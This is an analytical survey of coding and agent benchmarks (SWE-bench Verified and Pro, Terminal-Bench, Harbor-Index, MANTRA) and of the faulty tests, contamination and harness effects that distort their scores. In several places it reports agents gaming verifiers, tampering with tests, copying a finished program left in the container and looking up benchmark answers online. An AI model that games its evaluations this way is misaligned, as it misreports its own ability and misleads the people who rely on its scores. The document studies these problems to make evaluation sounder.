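OpenAI had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. These flags and a few other problems eliminated 68.3% of the tasks.

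OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on this set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores rose even among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so removing unfair tasks probably accounts for part of the gain.

The review concentrated on false fails. Developers could use a comment field to mention tests that were easy to cheat, but they did not rate whether the tests would accept wrong solutions. The SymPy task received the best possible rating for its tests, even though the special-case change would pass them.

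### The first audit of 2026

By early 2026, the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

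That percentage of the 138 difficult tasks is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If no agent could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, which o3 passed reliably. Their tests evidently accept some solutions, but they may accept wrong ones too.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task from the code checker Pylint is to improve diagrams of programs, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so any solution without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task description did not include. A second SymPy task describes one bug in a function, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests check all of them.

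OpenAI also found evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

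OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task, to see what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the reference solution of one task from its ID alone. GPT-5.2 produced the solution to another from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines that a fix had removed, which is weaker evidence because those lines were also in older public versions of the program. The examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were affected, so readers cannot tell how much memorisation raised the scores.

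The two faults reinforce each other because an unfair test rejects an agent that works only from the issue but accepts one that remembers the original solution. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, designed the new benchmark to have harder tasks, clearer instructions and less contamination. They left out small changes, and the average reference solution edits 107 lines in four files. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

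| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, to detect overfitting later |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases bought from start-ups | Only scores public |

The open-source projects' licences require derived programs to be open too. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. OpenAI's tests still found some contamination, but it was rarer than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete solution.

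To prevent unfair failures, people rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements, and named any new functions that the tests would use. One task asks the agent to add Google Books as a source for Open Library, an online catalogue of books. Its requirements include a function named `stage_from_google_books` and a rule that if a search for one book returns several results, the program must log a warning and store none of them.

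Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, so about two thirds of their passes depended on information that an ordinary issue might not contain.

Scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The lower score matches that of GPT-5 at medium effort with a limit of $2 per task. GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9% with that limit and 41.8% without it, so the rise overstates how much the models improved. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, according to *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

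### The second audit and the four faults

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the public set, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the set.

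OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro after five months. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks, so other researchers cannot check them or calculate scores on the sound tasks alone.

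OpenAI sorted the problems into four types. The real Open Library task states its requirements clearly, but invented changes to it can illustrate each type:

| Fault | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import `stage_from_google_books`, but the instruction does not give the name | False fail for a correct function with another name |
| Underspecified prompt | The instruction does not say what to do with several results, but the tests require the program to store none | False fail for an agent that reasonably stores the best match |
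| Low-coverage tests | The tests never try a search with several results | False pass for an agent that stores the wrong book |
| Misleading prompt | The instruction says to store the first result, but the tests require none | False fail for an agent that follows the instruction |

Three of the four faults mainly cause correct solutions to fail, which makes agents look worse than they are, whereas low-coverage tests let wrong solutions pass and make agents look better. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. This fault is easy to miss because reviewers have to think of a wrong solution that would pass.

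### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

If agents always failed broken tasks, the maximum score would be about 70%. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, or 587 passes. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks were sound, so an agent that passed all of them would still need to pass 105 of the 249 broken ones (42%) to reach that score. By the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it would need to pass 28% of them.

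Some of these passes can come from low-coverage tests, which accept both correct and incomplete solutions. An agent can also pass a strict or underspecified task by guessing what the tests expect, for example by choosing a function name that follows the project's naming conventions. Like BIRD's faulty reference answers, a broken task does not cause a grading error on every run.

Memorisation may account for other passes. Ganhotra points out that a footnote in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 mentioned evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro. Agents also sometimes pass by interfering with the tests.

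Because these faults push scores both up and down, the true success rate of a model that scores 80% on Pro could be higher or lower than 80%. Even a deserved pass means only that the change satisfied the tests, and a maintainer might still reject it.

The startup Datacurve tried to measure wrong verdicts directly by having a language model judge a sample of runs. It concluded that Pro's verifier was wrong in about a third of them, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. This estimate supports OpenAI's finding that the problem is widespread, but it depends on the judge's accuracy, and Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark.

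### Generating tasks from a company's own commits

A company can mine its own code history in the same way, and that code is unlikely to be in outside models' training data. Saxena, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents*, tried this at Microsoft, where developers were moving online services to a new platform. The move included switching between Windows and Linux, which required changing file paths, libraries and installation scripts. Developers had already moved 11 services by hand, which took 20 to 25 weeks per service.

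The developers also fixed bugs and added features while moving a service. If a benchmark gave an agent the service's old code and compared its changes with theirs, an agent that moved the service correctly would appear to have missed these unrelated changes.

Saxena and colleagues separated the relevant changes using short documents, each describing one part of the move, such as replacing a library. A document may list keywords to search for. If it gives only a description, such as "Windows drive names", a language model turns that into a search pattern. The software then searches the developers' commits (saved sets of changes) and assigns each matching piece to the document. When the platform's requirements change, developers edit a document and run the process again.

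The researchers tested this on four services with 137 documents and compared the results with benchmarks that developers had made by hand. Every item the software selected was also in the hand-made benchmark, so precision was 1 for all four services. Recall, the share of the hand-made benchmark that the software found, ranged from 0.25 to 0.67.

Saxena and colleagues call this recall "strong", which is hard to accept for the lowest figure. They report that an early version of the hand-made benchmarks contained obsolete files, which the software correctly omitted. But if the software missed a necessary change, an agent could fail at that change and the benchmark would not detect the failure.

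The proposed grading is also less reliable than running tests, because it compares an agent's edits with the developers' and allows only small differences in the text. An agent that replaced a Windows-only image library could lose marks for choosing a different library from the developers, even if its choice was equally suitable.

### The benchmarks that replaced SWE-bench

AI companies have moved away from Verified and added newer tests alongside Pro. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, still included Verified. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, dropped it but kept Pro and added DeepSWE. It also included FrontierCode and newer versions of FrontierSWE, Terminal-Bench and CursorBench.

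According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote 113 new tasks for 91 open-source projects for its DeepSWE benchmark, and kept the solutions from becoming public by never submitting them to those projects. Instead of borrowing existing tests, Datacurve wrote a verifier for each task that checks what the program does, not how the agent wrote it. GPT-5.5 led with 70% in May 2026, 16 percentage points ahead of the next model.

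FrontierCode tests whether a change is good enough for a project to accept. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They graded solutions on a weighted list of criteria, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, often because reviewers found mistakes in the original. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

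FrontierCode deliberately includes requirements that the instruction leaves out. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. OpenAI counted missing requirements as a fault in Pro only when an agent could not reasonably infer them. Whether a task is demanding or unfair therefore depends on what the reviewers consider reasonable, and experienced engineers may disagree.

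ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, lets the agent discover the requirements for itself. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that the agent receives a finished program that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. If the instructions are unclear, the agent can try an input on the original and see what happens.

Some companies also report scores on their own private benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 included a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)". Keeping tasks private reduces contamination, but Ganhotra objects that no one outside the company can check the grading. He wants every score, including those on internal benchmarks, to come with a record of audits, known faults and measures against leaks.

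Tasks written by experts cost far more than mined ones, so some of the new benchmarks are small. A score of 70% on 113 tasks has a standard error of about four points, compared with less than two on Pro's 731 tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long tasks, and the leading agents solved fewer than 30% of them. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score, 38.8%, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, so one faulty verifier could change a model's score by up to ten points.

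## Command-line tasks in containers: Terminal-Bench and Harbor-Index

Terminal-Bench, a project of Stanford University, the non-profit Laude Institute and volunteer contributors, collects hand-written tasks such as setting up a server or fitting a curve to laboratory data. SWE-bench can only cover code changes for which a project already has tests, but work of this kind comes with none, so someone has to write them. The agent types commands into a terminal inside a container, and a test script then examines the files and running programs the agent leaves there.

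### One task from start to finish

Terminal-Bench's *Tutorial* contains a complete task, though a simpler one than those in the benchmark. The agent has to create a pair of SSH keys, which are files for logging in to other computers, at two given paths. It must not protect them with a password. The container image, a template from which the harness starts a fresh container for each attempt, holds Ubuntu Linux and the SSH programs. The reference solution is a single command:

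```
ssh-keygen -t rsa -f ~/.ssh/id_rsa -N ""
```

When the agent stops, the harness copies the tests into the container and runs them, so the agent cannot read them while it works. In shortened form, the tests are:

```
assert private_key.exists()
assert public_key.exists()
assert private_perms == "600"
assert public_perms == "644"
```

The last two lines check that only the owner can read the private key and that everyone can read the public one.

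No test opens the two files, so an agent that gives them these permissions passes even if the files are empty or it sets a password despite the instruction. An agent that makes the public key readable only by its owner fails, although the instruction doesn't mention permissions and the keys would still work. The tutorial notes that a real task would need more tests, such as one for the format of the keys.

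Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* reproduces a task from the benchmark in which the agent receives measurements of a graphene sample. The agent has to fit curves to two peaks in the spectrum and save four numbers for each peak in `results.json`. The instruction specifies the name of each value so that the test script can find it.

In Terminal-Bench 3.0, the developers moved the tests to a second container. The harness copies the agent's output there, whether it is a compiled program, a database snapshot or an entire virtual machine. The developers say this blocks many ways of tampering with the grading. They can also regrade stored output after correcting a verifier.

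### Versions and scores

Terminal-Bench has changed often, as a table from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* shows. Snorkel AI is one of the project's sponsors.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks, more checking |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, harder tasks |
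| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, others repaired |

Version 2.0 was created partly because some tasks depended on the outside world. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, give the example of `download-youtube`, where a solution that worked one day might fail the next because YouTube kept changing its bot defences. Merrill and colleagues published the benchmark's main paper, which covers version 2.0, in January 2026. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in 16 categories, including security, scientific computing and games, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026).

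Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 87.6% on version 2.1 by October 2026, which left little room to tell the best models apart. Version 3.0, where the best score at launch was 34.4%, separated them better. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 12.7 points apart on it, compared with 4.9 points on version 2.1. On version 4.0, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Each of the 66 tasks is worth 1.5 points, so these three scores are too close to rank the models reliably.

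The version numbers now have a fixed meaning. If the first part changes, users have to rerun their agents. If the second part changes, they only have to regrade stored runs, and if the third changes, old results remain valid. Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as 4.0, with updated verifiers.

### What the repair of 28 tasks changed

Before releasing version 2.0, the developers had people and language models review the tasks and tested whether agents could exploit the graders. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. In 16, the verifier did not match the instruction. In 12, something external, such as a software package or a website, had changed after release. Eight had an unsuitable environment, often with too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one fault.

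Several repairs changed pass rates substantially. Buchanan and colleagues changed only the tests for `polyglot-c-py`, and the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%, so most of the work the old tests rejected had been correct. The pass rate for `overfull-hbox` fell from 53% to 37% after they fixed a fault in the task's environment that had left the verifier without the correct data and caused it to accept wrong answers.

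The repairs raised one agent's score by 12 points, but none of the 19 agents moved more than three places in the ranking. The rankings before and after the repairs had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.32 for the corrected BIRD questions. Terminal-Bench needed proportionally fewer repairs, and its agents probably differed more in ability, which makes a ranking more stable.

A mismatch between instruction and verifier can be fixed by changing either one. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, had earlier released its own corrected version, which added the verifier's unstated requirements to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because an added requirement can reveal part of the answer.

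### Why the hardest tasks are often broken

In September 2026, the Terminal-Bench team released Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks from many existing benchmarks. The team had converted 54 benchmarks to Harbor's task format, so that the same software could run all of them. Running agents on the full collection cost over $300,000, whereas a run on the final set costs a few hundred dollars. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* describes how the team narrowed the collection down:

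| Step | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Collect tasks from 54 benchmarks | 6,627 |
| Keep those that leading agents mostly fail | 1,311 |
| Remove those that a model judges faulty | 307 |
| Have people review and select | 100 |
| Repair the rest or drop them | 82 |

The team first filtered the tasks by testing Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on them. Each model attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 18 attempts per task. The team kept a task if at most six of these attempts succeeded.

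Because this filter keeps the tasks with the lowest pass rates, it raises the proportion of broken tasks. If 5% of the 6,627 tasks, or about 331, had a fault that made every attempt fail, all of them would pass the filter and make up about a quarter of the 1,311 tasks that remained.

### The audit by a model

Gemini 3 Flash then examined each of the 1,311 tasks in a sandbox, using two criteria the team gave it. For each task, it had the instruction, environment, tests, reference solution and 18 trajectories, with the verifier's output for each trajectory.

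The first is alignment between the tests and the instruction. Everything the tests check must follow from the instruction or the environment, and the tests must cover every requirement in the instruction. The SSH task above would fail on this point because no test checks for a password.

The second criterion, "essential difficulty", is that a task should be hard because it needs reasoning, specialist knowledge or many steps, not because the agent has to guess a function name, the wording of an error message or the number of decimal places. A task can meet the first criterion but not this one, for example if its instruction states an arbitrary formatting rule and agents fail only because they overlook it.

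To check Gemini's audit, the team had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat it on 74 tasks. Each model could accept a task, reject it or mark it as unsure, and the two gave the same verdict on 89% of the tasks. Cohen's kappa was 0.75, which implies that they would have agreed on about 56% by chance. The team preferred Gemini as the more cautious auditor because it never accepted a task that Opus rejected.

The agreement shows that the audit's results didn't depend much on which of the two models was used. But both models could overlook the same faults, and both could reject a sound task because they found its solution hard to follow. The audit removed 1,004 tasks, and Terminal-Bench gives no estimate of how many were sound but difficult.

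### Human review and repairs

Fourteen reviewers with experience in the relevant fields checked the remaining 307 tasks against the same two criteria. Three senior reviewers then chose 100, partly to cover a wide range of subjects. The human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. This share appears to refer to the 307 tasks, in which case about 100 broken tasks had still passed Gemini's cautious screening.

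The team gives three examples:

- In a task from GAIA2, which tests agents in a simulated world that changes while they work, a supporting program never triggered the events the agent was waiting for. Every attempt ran out of time.
- In a task from SWE-bench Pro, the tests required labels and log messages that the instruction did not specify, a fault OpenAI also found in that benchmark.
- In a task from CRUST-Bench, an agent could pass by writing a fixed value into the program, because the verifier never checked whether the program had done the calculation.

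The team ran the 100 selected tasks in repeated rounds. After each round, a model judge looked for false passes and false fails, and reviewers corrected the tasks involved. In FeatureBench, for example, the agent's container included the finished program, and stronger models had been copying it. In SkillsBench, the verifier used outdated spreadsheet values, so the team made it recalculate them. Eighteen of the 100 tasks did not make the final set.

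In an outside check of an 80-task draft, Buchanan and colleagues ran their own model-based audit on 34 random tasks. It flagged 14, and the Harbor team confirmed that 12 of these were faulty. People also found problems that the audit had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. Such errors are hard to detect without knowing the subject, because the task runs normally and the tests match the stated answer.

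GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness leads Harbor-Index with 25.6%, or 21 of the 82 tasks. Selecting tasks for difficulty puts some models at a disadvantage. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the nine models on the leaderboard, was also used to choose the tasks, so the set contains fewer of the tasks it can solve.

### The re-examination of 1,414 runs

The team then had a model judge re-examine all 1,414 runs that produced the results. For each run, the judge read the trajectory and could run commands, including the verifier, in the task's container.

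| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier: pass | 134 | 9 |
| Verifier: fail | 39 | 1,232 |

In the nine false passes, the agent had gamed the verifier. Faults in the verifier or the infrastructure caused the 39 false fails. The judge therefore agreed with about 97% of the verifier's verdicts.

That figure is high mainly because most runs failed, and a failed run is easy to grade correctly here. If all 39 false fails were correct solutions, the agents succeeded 173 times and the verifier rejected 23% of those successes (b in the earlier notation). The value of a is only 0.7%. The average success rate would be 12.2% instead of the reported 10.1%. The true b may be lower, since an infrastructure fault can also stop an agent that would have failed anyway.

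All of these figures depend on the judge, and Terminal-Bench does not report how often people agreed with the judge's verdicts. The team had also used a similar judge to find the faults it repaired, so a second search with nearly the same method would probably find few faults even if other kinds remained. Readers can at least inspect the trajectories and the judge's evidence, which the team has published.

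### Different harnesses, different solved tasks

Each model in Harbor-Index ran in two harnesses. One was Terminus-2, the Terminal-Bench team's own harness, which sends keystrokes to a terminal. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the other was the developer's own harness, and for six open models it was Claude Code. The totals were similar in both harnesses, but the solved tasks were often different:

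| Model | Solved only in the other harness | Solved in both | Solved only in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Six open models together | 23 | 4 | 20 |

The team concludes that weaker models depend more on the harness. The table is weak evidence for this, because each model made only about one attempt per task in each harness. A model that solves a few hard tasks by luck would probably solve different ones on a second run, even in the same harness. Repeated runs in one harness would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

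Terminus-2 handles only text, so an agent that needs to read a chess position from a picture has to reconstruct the board from pixel values. Among tasks solved in only one harness, 12 that required reading an image were solved in the other harness and 1 in Terminus-2. The rest split almost evenly, 37 to 39. Failing an image task in Terminus-2 is therefore weak evidence that a model can't understand images.

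The open models also made more tool calls in Terminus-2, an average of 41 per run compared with 22.5 in Claude Code, and took 19 minutes instead of 11. This may be partly because Terminus-2 requires every action to follow a strict text format, and the weaker models sometimes got the format wrong and had to repeat the action.

### Time limits

Speed matters because every run has a time limit. To set the limits for Harbor-Index, the team first gave Claude, Gemini and GPT models 24 hours per task. It then set most limits at 1.2 to 1.5 times the fastest model's time, or at three hours if every model failed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of time in about 11% of their runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 32%, and the open models in 31% to 46%.

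The open models took longer per step than GPT-5.5 or Gemini, though they did not take more steps. Even their successful runs took a median of nearly 15 minutes, compared with 8 or 9 for the other two. Some of this delay may come from the servers, because the team ran the open models through OpenRouter. The same model on faster hardware would exceed the time limit less often and score higher. The team defends its limits by saying that users want an agent to work quickly, which is reasonable, but the limits make the scores a mix of ability, speed and the quality of the service.

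To separate the effects of time and ability, Buchanan and colleagues gave agents up to 32 times the normal time limit on Terminal-Bench 2.1. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, but most of this gap disappeared with more time. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had therefore mostly slowed these models down rather than kept them from solving the tasks. Even with longer limits, the smaller open models stopped improving well before they had solved all the tasks.

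Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a uniform eight-hour time limit, which its developers say the best models rarely reach. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.8% and 34.4% on version 3.0, and Snorkel AI lists them at 44.5% and 37.3% on version 4.0. The longer limit may have helped Fable 5 more, but the developers also repaired and removed tasks, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the time limit.

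### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and UniACE

Other projects have compared harnesses across several benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs. They used specialised harnesses for most benchmarks and added a general one for three of them. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. They also used a language model to help search the trajectories, and found agents that looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Through the same search, they found leaked data in one τ-bench harness and excluded its results. The published scores still included the ungraded conversations that Liu later found.

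Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, instead ran models from seven benchmarks in a single shared harness and kept each benchmark's own success criteria. Many scores changed greatly:

| Benchmark | Model | Original score | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database tasks | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
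| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed the database tasks because the original harness could not interpret its text commands. Structured tool calls removed most of these errors, so the new score is probably a better measure of the model's ability.

The retail results are harder to accept. GPT-4o is generally much stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet it scored 27 points lower. Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed tool calls or broke the required format. If so, using the same harness for every model put GPT-4o at a new disadvantage, since a harness can suit one model better than another.

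Changing the harness altered total scores by different amounts in Harbor-Index and UniACE, partly because the two made different comparisons. Harbor-Index compared two harnesses on the same tasks, while UniACE compared its own runs with published scores. Differences in model settings and simulated customers could also have contributed to the score changes in UniACE.

### Why a fixed list of failure types did not work

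The Terminal-Bench team also studied why agents failed. For version 2.0, researchers listed types of failure, had people label a sample of runs, and adjusted a model judge until its labels matched theirs. The judge then labelled the remaining runs.

The Harbor-Index team listed 18 types of failure, from planning to checking the result. Six people labelled 200 runs in two independent passes, which took about 66 hours, but they agreed too little for the labels to be useful. About 30% of the tasks required expertise outside computer science just to understand the instruction. The software engineering runs averaged 63 turns, and annotators who focused on different parts of a run reached different explanations. Many runs contained several mistakes, none of them clearly the main one. Sometimes the task was broken, so there was no agent error to label.

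The team dropped six of the original 18 types at once, and after 14 rounds of changes to the judge's prompt, only six remained usable. A second list, based on eight published papers, had similar problems. A trajectory rarely shows whether an agent lacked a fact or reasoned badly about it. Judges also blamed agents for not checking their work against tests that the agents could not see.

The team then let the judge describe each failure freely and cite evidence from the run. This avoids forcing a run into the wrong category, but a plausible explanation can still be false. Giving the agent a hint that addresses the supposed cause and running it again would be a better test, but the team has postponed this because of its cost. For example, if a chess agent failed because it misread the board, it should do better when the instruction lists the position of every piece.

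## Tasks written by language models and checked by a logic solver: MANTRA

The Harbor-Index team used models to look for faults in existing tasks. Models can also write new tasks and answer keys much faster than people can, but their mistakes then become part of the test. A model can write thousands of faulty tasks that nobody reads. People also make mistakes when they write tasks, even if they are experts. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports serious problems in more than a quarter of the tasks it examined from 168 benchmarks, including tasks written by experts.

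In template-based benchmarks such as KAMI, a person writes the formula behind each answer key, which limits the variety of tasks. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model, GPT-5.4, which is given a procedural manual, such as a company's purchasing rules, and a description of the agent's tools. The model interprets the rules twice, once to write a task with checks for grading it and once to write a formal version of the rules. A logic solver then searches for trajectories on which the checks and the formal rules give different results. Once a task has been created, grading a run requires only code.

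### A rule as a formula

A satisfiability solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For "a and not b", it finds that a must be true and b false. For "a and not a", it reports that no values work. MANTRA uses Z3, a solver from Microsoft that can also handle numbers and text.

Take the rule "verify the customer's identity before giving a refund", and suppose an agent makes three tool calls. Let Vᵢ mean that call i verifies the identity and Rᵢ that call i gives a refund. The rule becomes

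¬R₁ ∧ (R₂ → V₁) ∧ (R₃ → (V₁ ∨ V₂))

The first call must not be a refund. A refund in the second call requires verification in the first, and a refund in the third requires verification in the first or second. If an agent looks up the order, verifies the identity and then gives the refund, V₂ and R₃ are true and all three parts of the formula hold. If it instead gives the refund second and verifies the identity third, R₂ is true but V₁ is false, so the agent fails.

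An agent that never gives a refund also satisfies this formula. MANTRA therefore has a second kind of ordering check, which requires both calls to occur, with at least one refund after a verification:

(V₁ ∧ R₂) ∨ (V₁ ∧ R₃) ∨ (V₂ ∧ R₃)

The two kinds of check miss different mistakes:

| The agent's three calls | Any refund must follow a verification | A refund must occur after a verification |
|---|---|---|
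| Look up order, verify, refund | Pass | Pass |
| Look up order, refund, verify | Fail | Fail |
| Look up order, verify, look up order again | Pass | Fail |
| Refund, verify, refund | Fail | Pass |

Other checks simply require or forbid a call, with or without particular arguments, or accept any of several alternatives.

### From the manual to a task

Software first divides the manual into passages at its headings, and a model adds links where one passage refers to another. A sampling program then picks groups of two to four passages, favouring related ones and those it has used least. Larger groups tend to produce harder tasks. For each group, the model selects the relevant tools and writes four scenarios. Each scenario contains an instruction for the agent and a set of facts, such as whether an item is in stock. The agent can look up some of these facts with its tools, and the instruction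 states the others.

In one scenario, an employee needs a Dell monitor, which the warehouse has in stock. The purchasing manual says to take hardware from the warehouse if possible and to consider ordering it only if it is out of stock. The agent must therefore check the inventory and assign a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor, and it must not create a purchase order. The language model turns these requirements into checks on the agent's trajectory.

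The model also translates the passages into what Anand and colleagues call a world model, which lists the conditions that must hold before the agent uses each tool and what changes afterwards. For example, the agent may assign a warehouse worker only after checking the inventory. All scenarios from the same group of passages share one world model.

### When the two versions disagree

The solver first searches for a trajectory that passes every check but breaks a condition in the world model. In an early version of the monitor task, the checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign the worker, but did not specify the order. The solver found a trajectory in which the agent assigned the worker before looking up the inventory.

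Such a conflict can mean that the checks are too weak or that the world model is too strict, and the solver's output does not show which. A language model acting as a judge first reviews all the conflicts from one group of passages and, if they point to a common fault in the world model, proposes a repair. If a conflict remains, the judge changes the checks for that scenario. For the monitor, it added a check that the inventory lookup must come before the assignment. The solver then runs again, for up to five rounds.

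A second search looks for checks that are too strict. For each check, the solver tries to find a trajectory that the world model allows and that passes all the other checks but fails this one. If it finds one, the judge decides whether to remove the check.

If these rounds don't resolve a conflict, a person can review it on a web page that shows the scenario, its checks, the conflicting trajectory and suggested repairs. The reviewer can edit the checks or the world model, and the software cannot overwrite these edits without approval. For the published benchmark, the researchers skipped this review and discarded the unresolved scenarios.

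### The 285 tasks

| Domain | Words in manual | Tools | Scenarios written | Passed both searches | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company purchasing | 566 | 20 | 166 | 65 | 63 |
| Doctor in a video game | 1,338 | 23 | 162 | 53 | 47 |
| Aircraft cabin safety | 16,644 | 148 | 164 | 43 | 43 |
| Retail, from τ²-bench | 1,158 | 16 | 75 | 47 | 44 |
| Airline, from τ²-bench | 1,313 | 14 | 80 | 57 | 57 |
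| Telecom, from τ²-bench | 3,715 | 13 | 56 | 32 | 31 |
| Total | | | 703 | 297 | 285 |

The automatic process accepted 42% of the scenarios, with rates from 26% for cabin safety to 71% for the airline. Anand and colleagues describe the manuals as 1,158 to 16,644 words long, but the purchasing manual is shorter than that. They wrote that manual for the benchmark and call the other five "real-world", but one of the five is a fan wiki's guide to playing a doctor in the game *Sneaky Sasquatch*.

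Most of the conflicts that remained after all five rounds came from ambiguous passages. Discarding them makes the answer keys more reliable but also removes many of the rules that an employee would find hardest to apply.

### What the solver missed

The researchers read all the tasks that passed both searches, removed a few, and edited the checks of some others. They found no case where the language model had made the same mistake in both the checks and the world model. A search for logical conflicts could not have revealed most of the faults they did find. For example, some checks required an exact delivery address, so an agent that wrote "United Kingdom" instead of "UK" would fail. Some airline checks expected city names where the booking tool needed airport codes.

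Another fault came from the sampling. According to a passage in the game's manual, a diabetic patient needs insulin or a food high in glucose, such as cookies. The checks required cookies because the passage listing other suitable foods was outside the sample.

Some rules do not fit the format at all. For example, one rule in the cabin safety manual is not to tell passengers about a bomb threat. A check could forbid every announcement, which is too broad, or one exact sentence, which an agent could get around by rephrasing.

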